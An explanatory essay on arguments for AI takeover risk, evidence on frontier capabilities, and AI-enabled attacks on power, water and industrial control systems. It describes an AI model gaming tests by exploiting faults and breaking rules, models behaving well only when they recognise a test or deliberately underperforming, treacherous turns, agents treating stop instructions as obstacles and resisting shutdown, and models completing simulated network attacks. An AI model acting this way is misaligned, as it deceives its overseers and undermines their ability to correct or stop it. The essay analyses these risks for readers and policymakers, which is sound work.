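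Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers would have only one chance to get a superintelligence's safety right. All the earlier tests would take place while it was still too weak to overpower anyone, or on weaker predecessors. The first test of a system that could overpower people would be a real one, and humanity could not recover from a failure. Grey and Segerie describe a related danger, the "treacherous turn", in which a system appears aligned during training and shows different priorities once it is capable enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think we can predict that people would lose to a superintelligence without knowing how, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a top chess program without being able to predict a single move.

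The comparison with evolution has limits. Natural selection had no plan, could not inspect a brain and never went back to correct a mistake, whereas developers can change the training when they see a bad result. They also train models on human writing, which is full of human values. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a model can learn to predict people's values without sharing them, and that developers can correct only the faults they notice. Both replies seem right, but they are better grounds for serious doubt about a superintelligence's goals than for near-certainty that everyone will die.

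A superintelligence with the wrong goals might still leave room for people. Gallow notes that people might obstruct some of its aims and be useful for others. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a being with far better technology could find more efficient helpers than humans. That may be true, but whether a superintelligence would leave room for people depends on its goals, which Yudkowsky and Soares themselves argue nobody can predict. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend the main steps of the argument without needing as much confidence. In a reply to critics, they argue that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones, that such systems can be expected to seek power and self-preservation, and that alignment techniques have had uninspiring results so far.

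### The intelligence explosion

A system with bad goals is dangerous only if it is capable enough, and in some versions of the argument, AI becomes capable very suddenly. These versions are based on I. J. Good's reasoning from 1965. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could then build an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

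Bostrom turned this into a simple formula in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals the design effort divided by how hard the system is to improve. If both stay constant, intelligence rises by the same amount each month. If the AI does the design work, and its effort grows in step with its intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially, with each doubling taking as long as the last. If improvement also becomes easier as the system gets more intelligent, each doubling takes less time. For example, if the first doubling takes nine months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into eighteen months. In one of Bostrom's own models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and grows without bound as the time approaches 18 months.

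Nothing real becomes infinite, so the question is when growth will slow. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve of this type to the world's population and found that it would become infinite by 2026, but the population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

Thorstad uses the population forecast as a warning and gives several reasons to expect AI's growth to slow too. One is that good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteen-fold, and companies kept up the pace by spending vastly more on research.

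Bottlenecks could also limit how much AI speeds up progress. If a process has ten equally long steps and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the whole process becomes only ten times faster, because the remaining step takes as long as before. Building chip factories and power stations might be such steps. Thorstad also points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and predictions of how proteins fold. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers' intelligence grew by as much.

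Growth can still speed up when ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of a system's ability also doubles its research output, but makes the next doubling one and a half times as hard. The next doubling then takes only three-quarters as long (1.5 ÷ 2), so growth speeds up. If the next doubling were three times as hard, it would take one and a half times as long, and growth would slow. Thorstad's historical examples show that difficulty rises, but not whether it rises faster than the output of AI researchers who can work around the clock and copy themselves. Thorstad argues only that an explosion is an extraordinary prediction that needs much better evidence than its defenders have given, not that it is impossible.

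*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to this sort of criticism, judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that using AI to improve AI could quickly change what models can do, by enough to matter for safety. This more modest claim is probably the important one. A safety team that needs a year to test a new model would fall behind if the model's successor arrived in three months, even if the rapid growth ended soon afterwards.

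### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom argues that if one project's AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or months, rival projects would have no time to catch up. The leading project could gain what he calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources big enough to achieve complete world domination. Its AI could then impose its goals on everyone, even if those goals were flawed. If the growth took decades instead, several projects would probably have comparable systems, and people would have time to notice problems and respond.

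In the best-known version of the argument, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed, an intelligence explosion produces a single dominant system with such a decisive advantage that nobody can stop it. Other versions don't require an explosion. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith based an argument on more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money and social influence, which AI systems could acquire gradually. Together the systems would still need enough power to overcome human resistance, but no single system would have to get far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky and Soares also assume only that somebody eventually builds a superintelligence. An AI system could cause a severe disaster that didn't permanently disempower humanity without either an explosion or a decisive advantage.

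Some versions of the argument assume slower progress rather than an intelligence explosion. Thorstad argues that their defenders must explain how weaker systems, facing better-prepared opponents, could still destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that. The comparison is useful but incomplete because, unlike a nuclear war, an AI system that opposed people could search for survivors and adapt to their defences. It could also permanently disempower people without killing most of them.

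People may want a decisive advantage for themselves, too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if countries race to build AI that at least matches the best humans at every intellectual task, a takeover by misaligned AI becomes more likely, because racing leaves less time for safety. Some people favor racing because they think the first country to control such AI could dominate the rest, but the paper questions whether winning would bring complete domination. A government that believed in this advantage might therefore help create the danger even if the advantage did not exist.

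### Is intelligence the same as power?

The argument assumes that a sufficiently intelligent system could achieve its goals even if people opposed it. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this assumption. They think power is what matters, and define it as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that people became powerful through tools and institutions, with little change in their biology, and that AI is another tool. In their view, a superintelligence would therefore have to compete with people who also use AI.

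Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects over decades. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which gives companies, regulators and users many opportunities to intervene. Many of an AI system's limits depend on what others allow it to do and how fast institutions change, so it cannot overcome them by redesigning itself. They therefore do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. They also think people can keep AI under control without first solving the alignment problem, and that doing so does not look particularly hard.

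Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, objected that there is no evolutionary reason for humans to be the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that some events are so unpredictable that even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong. They believe good human teams are already close to that limit, which is not biological. If they are right about persuasion, one of the abilities in the first premise would be much less frightening than it sounds.

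External limits are a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be powerful as soon as someone switched it on, but people are likely to relax those limits over time. A company that restricts its agent to reading emails may let it send them once it has proved useful, then let it make payments. A capable system might also get around a limit by exploiting a software flaw or persuading an employee. People who use AI themselves would be better able to counter a superintelligence than people without it, but if they rely on the same misaligned models, their tools may work against them. Their position is strongest when they have separate AI tools that they have good reason to trust.

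In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on different grounds. oliviahelens reads their central argument as inferring from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with earlier technologies, and from that continuity that it is normal. These steps are open to question, because something can arrive slowly and still be unlike anything before it. But gradual change does give people time to react, which weakens the versions of the argument for AI's danger that depend on surprise, even if AI turns out not to be normal.

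### Do today's models maximise anything?

Today's language models do not look much like Bostrom's paperclip maker, which pursues one goal without limit. They answer a question and stop, they can help with a poem and a tax return in the same conversation, and developers can change their behaviour considerably with a few instructions. Gallow asks why an intelligent system should have desires at all, given that most technology is useful without any. Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, has since argued that trained systems generally do not try to maximise the reward used to train them. Reward shapes a system's habits during training, but those habits need not include seeking more reward.

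This objection is strong against the theorem, which is about agents that maximise, but weaker against the general worry. A system can cause trouble without maximising anything if it pursues a task over a long period, works around obstacles and treats a human instruction to stop as one of them. Customers want work finished, so companies have strong reasons to train AI agents to persist at long tasks and work around obstacles. Agents can learn to treat an instruction to stop as an obstacle without anyone training them to do so on purpose.

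A system with a small task and a short deadline, like Gallow's milk-fetching robot, has little to gain from acquiring power. Developers could therefore reduce the danger by keeping tasks narrow and making stopping on request part of each task. But businesses will want agents for jobs like running a supply chain, which has no natural end and nearly always benefits from more resources.

Mathematics alone cannot show whether such agents would resist shutdown. *The Veto Variable* treats it as an open empirical question whether the most advanced models internally represent shutdown as a cost. A model might accept shutdown because it values human control, has no lasting goals, or has not yet met a situation in which resisting would work, and its behaviour would look the same in all three cases.

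## How close is AI to outsmarting people?

The superintelligence argument starts from the premise that AI systems can become better than people at planning, science and persuasion. Researchers can test this premise more directly than the others, by giving people and models the same work. By December 2026, AI had solved famous mathematical problems that human experts had failed to solve, yet the best models still fell short on everyday office work.

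### Long tasks

An AI system that tried to escape human control would need to complete many steps without help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon to track how well models handle long tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled contractors on most of the tasks, which are mainly in software. It then gives each AI agent six tries at every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

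The two hours in a "two-hour horizon" refer to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

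In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. That figure is already out of date. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

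Progress explains only part of the jump from half an hour to a week, because doing a task "reliably" is a stricter standard than succeeding half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimates for the best public models in early 2026 as about 12 hours at 50% success (with a range of 5 to 61 hours) but only about an hour and a half at 80%. Between those two points, making a task eight times shorter cuts the odds of failure to a quarter. If the same pattern holds for shorter tasks, the odds fall to one failure for every sixteen successes at about 11 minutes. A model that can sometimes do more than a day's work may therefore still fail at a ten-minute job about once in 17 tries.

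Long horizons are also hard to measure. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When METR (2026) introduced that set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long ones. Cheating makes the measurements even less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited faults in the tests or broke the rules instead of doing the work, and its measured time horizon depended heavily on how the testers counted those attempts.

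### AI research and mathematics

The intelligence explosion argument depends on AI systems being able to do AI research, because such systems could speed up their own improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running models after training.

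People still decide what to work on. In an earlier post from September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI calculates that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour in its research organisation. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. In the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI believes it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

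A small experiment gives some idea of how quickly AI tools are improving. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight working hours to make a training program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on a single task with a clear measure of success, so the gain may be smaller in research where it is harder to tell which result is better.

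The largest claim about research speed comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

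Even if AI speeds up research, progress may not keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate until AI became superintelligent. Davidson argues that if research has already doubled in speed, a shortage of computing power for experiments must limit progress less than some economists supposed. The shortage could still slow progress later, as AI takes over more of the other work.

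The most striking evidence of superhuman ability comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in the field. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. If every agent ran throughout, they did about a century of continuous work in total.

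Credit for the result is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents were less original than they first appeared. They still completed a proof that nobody else had published, and did it faster than any human team could have.

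### Persuasion

An AI system that can't do something for itself might persuade a person to do it. The best evidence on persuasion comes from three experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. The experiments involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers measured how much a conversation with a model changed people's agreement with a political statement, which they rated from 0 to 100.

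On average, the conversations moved people's views by about 9 points compared with a control group. The most persuasive combination of methods moved them by about 16 points, and by about 26 among people who had initially disagreed. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue by up to 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less.

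The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The researchers checked more than 466,000 factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. With the most persuasive combination of methods, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with about 16% on average.

These are large effects for a short conversation, but they do not show that AI can talk people into anything. The participants had agreed to take part and risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy. An engineer asked by an AI system to disable a safety control could lose their job for doing it, and can check the request with a colleague. The experiments also did not compare the models with trained human persuaders, so they do not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not do much better than such people at persuading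 others to act against their own interests.

### Recognising a test

Safety testers assume that a model behaves in a test much as it will in ordinary use. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and records of conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people.

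The best models of 2025 were therefore worse than people at recognising tests, and a model that recognises a test when asked might not behave differently as a result. But the models in that study are now more than a year old. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and their consensus document from Singapore treats this as a serious problem for safety testing. A model might hide dangerous abilities, or behave well only when it detects a test.

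Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations, but recognises four in five tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in only 1% of tests, so its developers will underestimate the problem by a factor of five. Running more tests of the same kind won't correct the error, because the model will recognise the same share of them. Abilities are also harder to measure, because a model can look weaker than it is by deliberately doing badly, or stronger by cheating.

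### Where models still fall short

Researchers often call AI's abilities "jagged", because a system may do very well at a hard task and fail at one that seems easier. Software and mathematics are particularly easy to train AI in, because a computer can check many of the answers. Developers can have a model practise millions of times and reward it when it succeeds. It is harder to train a model to choose good research questions, because it may take years to find out whether a choice was good.

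Some of the tasks that METR added in November depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI systems and found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on the research group Epoch AI's own office work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

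Companies' internal records also suggest that time horizons overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. The projected horizon for 1 September, at an 80% success rate, was 26.7 hours, while Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's data was about 12 minutes.

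Part of this gap may come from differences in what the two measures count. METR's contractors are new to each task and need time to learn what an employee already knows, so a task that takes them two hours might take an employee much less. The 26.7-hour figure is also extrapolated from scores on other tests rather than measured by METR. Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the tasks researchers give to agents may be impossible for anyone. Even so, most jobs are full of unclear instructions and missing information, and a system trying to take power would face those too, along with people trying to stop it.

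Some models also guess when they do not know the answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often they do this with a test called AA-Omniscience. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of saying it did not know. In October, the figure was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A model that knows a lot can still have a high rate, because the rate counts only the questions it fails to answer correctly. But a single confident mistake can make a long plan fail. Gemini's low score suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

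### One field or all of them?

In most accounts of an AI takeover, the AI would have to plan, persuade people, break into computer systems and avoid detection, all while people were trying to stop it. Being the best in the world at one of these would not make up for being very bad at another, unless the AI could find a substitute, such as paying a person to do what it could not.

AI can be much better in some fields than in others. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found that time horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. If both double every four months, computer use would stay behind, but it would take only about two years to reach the level that software and reasoning had in July 2025. A weakness that protects people today may therefore not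 protect them for long, even if AI remains much better at other things.

Failed attempts also matter less in mathematics than they would in a takeover. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each try. After 1,000 independent tries it will almost certainly have succeeded at least once, and the failures will have used up only computing time. An agent with a 1% chance of evading its developer's controls would probably get caught long before it succeeded, provided that somebody was watching and could see the failed attempts. A high failure rate is therefore much more reassuring about takeover than about scientific progress.

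### When might AI surpass people at everything?

Forecasts vary widely, partly because people are predicting different things. The shortest timelines assume that recent acceleration will continue. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extrapolates from the speed-up at Anthropic and finds that, if it compounds, superintelligence would arrive within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and it would fail if computing power or human judgement limited further progress.

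The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is the speed of progress in mathematics. In a debate later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

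A Forecasting Research Institute survey panel gave even later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) answered 2047. Both groups answered in April and May, before the Navier–Stokes result and METR's assessment of Anthropic, and news of either might have led them to give earlier dates. But they also had to assume that AI would reach this level before 2100, so anyone who doubted that would otherwise have given a later date.

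## How could AI disrupt power, water and other infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger a society, such as power, water, finance, hospitals and communications. Most of what an AI model produces has no effect until a person acts on it, but infrastructure software already opens valves and switches circuits, so whoever can instruct that software can cause physical effects. Attackers could use AI to break into these systems, or operators could install AI that makes mistakes. Better security against break-ins would not prevent those mistakes.

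### How software reaches physical equipment

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. *ICS-SimLab* (2025), a paper on simulating such systems for security research, gives chemical plants and water treatment works as examples of where it is used. Programmable logic controllers, or PLCs, do much of the monitoring and control. They are small, rugged computers wired to sensors and to the motors, valves and switches they control. A PLC reads its sensors, runs a short program, sets its outputs and starts again, typically many times a second.

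Suppose a controller starts a pump when a sensor shows that the water in a tank is less than two metres deep, and stops it at four metres. If somebody changes the upper limit to forty metres, the pump will keep running while the tank overflows, because the program only compares the sensor reading with the limit. Engineers therefore add separate protection, such as an overflow pipe or a second controller used only to shut off the pump in an emergency. Unlike the pipe, the second controller is a computer that could also be hacked.

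Utilities expect this equipment to last for decades, so much of it dates from a time when control networks had no outside connections. Many older controllers carry out any correctly formatted command without checking who sent it, which was reasonable when only people inside the building could send one. Companies have since connected their plants to the internet so that engineers and suppliers can monitor them from elsewhere, and some owners do not realise that a contractor's remote connection has left a controller exposed.

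Fixing a flaw in a control system is also much harder than fixing one in an office computer. The operator may have to stop the plant to install an update, and a faulty update could stop it for longer. Experimenting on a working control system is unrealistic and sometimes hazardous, so *ICS-SimLab* builds simulated ones. If a plant installs updates only during a yearly maintenance stop, a flaw made public at a random time will stay open for six months on average, even if the manufacturer has a fix ready immediately. Some devices may never get a fix. TechCentral.ie's *AI-backed campaign targets vulnerable Siemens S7 devices* (2026) reports that many of the controllers targeted in a recent hacking campaign run software that is no longer supported.

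### The August 2026 warning

The clearest public case of attackers using AI against operational technology is a campaign against Siemens controllers in the United States. On 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency announced that attackers were targeting these controllers with AI-generated scripts (NSA, 2026). The full warning, issued with four other federal agencies, is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026). The attackers concentrated on manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings, and some of the controllers they targeted are safety controllers.

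The agencies do not say who the attackers are. They judge that the activity is probably long-running reconnaissance, meant to develop tools and prepare for later disruption. The attackers also wrote data to controllers, which the agencies think may have been a test or a preparation. But the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a university summary of the warning, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

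Information about the flaws was already public. According to the agencies, AI helped by "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to turn that information into working tools. They do not say how large the reduction was, so the warning is better evidence that attackers use AI than of how much difference it makes. AI probably makes the most difference to people who could not previously have attempted such an attack, and the least to a government that already employs specialists in industrial control.

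Attackers can exploit exposed controllers with or without AI. In spring 2026, American agencies warned that hackers linked to Iran were attacking another manufacturer's controllers at government facilities, water systems and energy companies. The attacks had caused financial losses and disrupted operations since March, according to a news report reposted by Fixed Intel. They did more confirmed harm than the Siemens campaign, but they show how vulnerable the targets are and should not count as evidence about AI.

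Getting into a controller is also only part of an attack. Stopping a process may be fairly easy, since plants often shut down automatically when they detect a problem. To damage the equipment or poison the water, attackers usually need to know what each valve does, how the process responds and which protections would activate. Each plant has its own layout and program, so knowledge of one plant may be of little use at another.

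### Two simulated attacks

The best public evidence on what AI can do without human help comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI built two "cyber ranges", simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses that a model can attack safely. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's office network and takes 32 steps to complete. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system and takes seven.

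*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same computing budget, the average on the office network rose from 1.7 steps to 9.8 over that period. Giving a model ten times the budget, which requires money but no skill, improved results by up to 59%. The best single run completed 22 steps, more than two-thirds of the total, but those steps would have taken a human expert only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours needed for the whole attack. AISI later raised that estimate to 20 hours. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

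Models improved quickly after that. The table gives the number of complete attacks, and all the dates are in 2026.

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Best models up to February | None (best run 22 of 32 steps) | None (best run 3 of 7 steps) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | None |
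| Claude Opus 5, July | 8 of 10 | None |
| Kimi K3, July | 1 of 10 | Not reported |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model failed on the industrial range in April. It got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the same model completed the range three times.

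Anthropic's report on Opus 5 reproduces AISI's July findings on the model word for word. Opus 5 did better on the office network than Mythos Preview had, but neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5 ever completed the industrial range. AISI draws no strong conclusion about Opus 5's ability to attack operational technology, which seems right given how few attempts there were. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and a model that succeeds one time in five would fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time.

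Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run real network because they contain no defenders and don't penalise a model for setting off an alarm. The testers also give the model a way in and tell it what to attack. AISI has since built a third range, "Doing Life", which resembles the office network but adds basic protection such as anti-virus software. No model had completed it by July, although Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23. Anthropic ran another test, from the security firm Irregular, in which the simulated network has monitoring that responds to the attacker. With their safeguards turned off, Opus 5 completed 33.7% of those challenges and Mythos 5 completed 47.0%. Defences help, but the best models can already get past some of them.

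The July results may understate what models could do by December, because Anthropic has since found that its Mythos 5.1 model matches or beats Mythos 5 across the company's own cyber tests.

### When anyone can download the attacker

Kimi K3 has the worst result of the newer models in the table, but it may be the most important one for a small utility because it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American government counterpart, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the office attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, about three months after the first model of any kind had done so. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

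The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model, but nobody can do this with copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the gap at 6 to 7 months.

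If a plant installs updates only once a year, an ability that only a few companies control at one maintenance stop could be free to download before the next. Computing costs would not deter many people either. AISI estimates that a full attempt at one of its ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's early-2026 model, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices an attacker can afford to fail nine times in ten, provided nobody notices the failed attempts. Large companies employ people to watch for them, but a rural water district may have nobody monitoring its systems at night.

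### AI that operators install

Operators have good reasons to use AI themselves. It can predict which pump is about to fail, forecast electricity demand or suggest a better dose of a treatment chemical. In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and partners from several other countries published guidance on using AI safely in these systems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Many of its warnings would apply even if nobody attacked a plant.

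One risk is drift, which happens when conditions at a plant change after a model has learned from past data. Suppose a water company trains a model to set the chlorine dose from ten years of river readings, and then a new factory upstream changes what is in the river. The model keeps producing doses that look normal but suit the old river. An ordinary controller can also end up with the wrong settings, but an engineer can read its program and find the number that needs changing. A trained model has no such line to correct, so someone has to notice that the results are getting worse.

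It is also hard to explain why a model produced a particular output. If a model recommends closing a valve, the operator may have two minutes to decide whether there is a real leak or just a dirty sensor. The model is useless if operators always overrule it, but if they never do, they have in effect handed over control. Staff who rely on it for years may also lose the skill to run the plant without it.

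False alarms make that choice harder. Suppose a model checks 100,000 readings a month, of which 100 reflect a fault. It catches 99% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy readings. Operators will then see 99 real alarms and 999 false ones, so about ten in eleven alarms will be false even though the model is 99% accurate. Operators who learn that most alarms are false start to ignore them.

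The agencies are also concerned about AI leading a plant to bypass its safety procedures. A model that aims for maximum output could learn that a slow start-up check costs production, much as Wiener's imaginary bottle factory ran for output alone. The agencies advise that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology. Their guidance has four principles:

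- Understand AI. Staff should know its particular risks and how to build and maintain it securely.
- Consider whether AI suits the job. The operator should have a definite need for it, and should settle how it will handle the plant's data and what the supplier must disclose.
- Establish governance and assurance. Somebody must be responsible for the system, and must test it before and after it goes into use.
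- Embed oversight and failsafes. People must stay in charge of important decisions, and the plant must fail safely when the AI is wrong.

This is sensible advice, but it is not legally binding, and much of it requires staff and money that small utilities lack. The last principle matters most. If an overflow pipe or an independent cut-off limits what can go wrong, a bad recommendation only wastes some chemical or stops production for a day. In the hypothetical accident with the treatment chemical, a pump that could not physically deliver a dangerous dose would have protected all sixty people, however badly the agent misread its sensor.

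The agencies' advice also matters for security. An AI system needs data and often a connection to its supplier, so an operator who installs one to make a plant more reliable may also give attackers another way in.

### Defenders, deterrence and the missing blackout

AI helps defenders as well as attackers. AISI used several models to look for weaknesses in its own computing platform, and one of them found a serious one for under £150. It would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data through a chain of five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this chain. The AI for the whole project cost less than £1,000, which even a modest utility could afford.

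But finding a weakness protects nobody until somebody fixes it. AISI can change its own platform, while a water company with a 20-year-old controller may know exactly what is wrong and still have to wait for the next shutdown or for the money to replace it. Industrial systems have also received less attention. In *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever*, Nozomi Networks complains that the founding partners in Anthropic's programme for defenders came mainly from office computing, with industrial control largely missing. Nozomi sells security for industrial systems, so it has a commercial interest in saying this, but the complaint is plausible. AI therefore seems likely to favour defenders where software is easy to update and attackers where it is not. Utilities can reduce the attackers' advantage without AI by taking their controllers off the open internet, which is one of the five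 agencies' main recommendations.

Another reply is that governments able to black out a rival's cities have mostly chosen not to, because the rival could retaliate. Deterrence probably explains some of this restraint, but it is weaker against attackers nobody can identify, and the agencies have not publicly identified anyone behind the Siemens campaign. It also did not prevent the Iran-linked attacks, perhaps because the damage was too small to provoke a serious response. A criminal group using a downloaded model has no cities that a victim could attack in return. If AI mainly lets less skilled people attempt such attacks, it adds attackers whom the threat of retaliation deters least.

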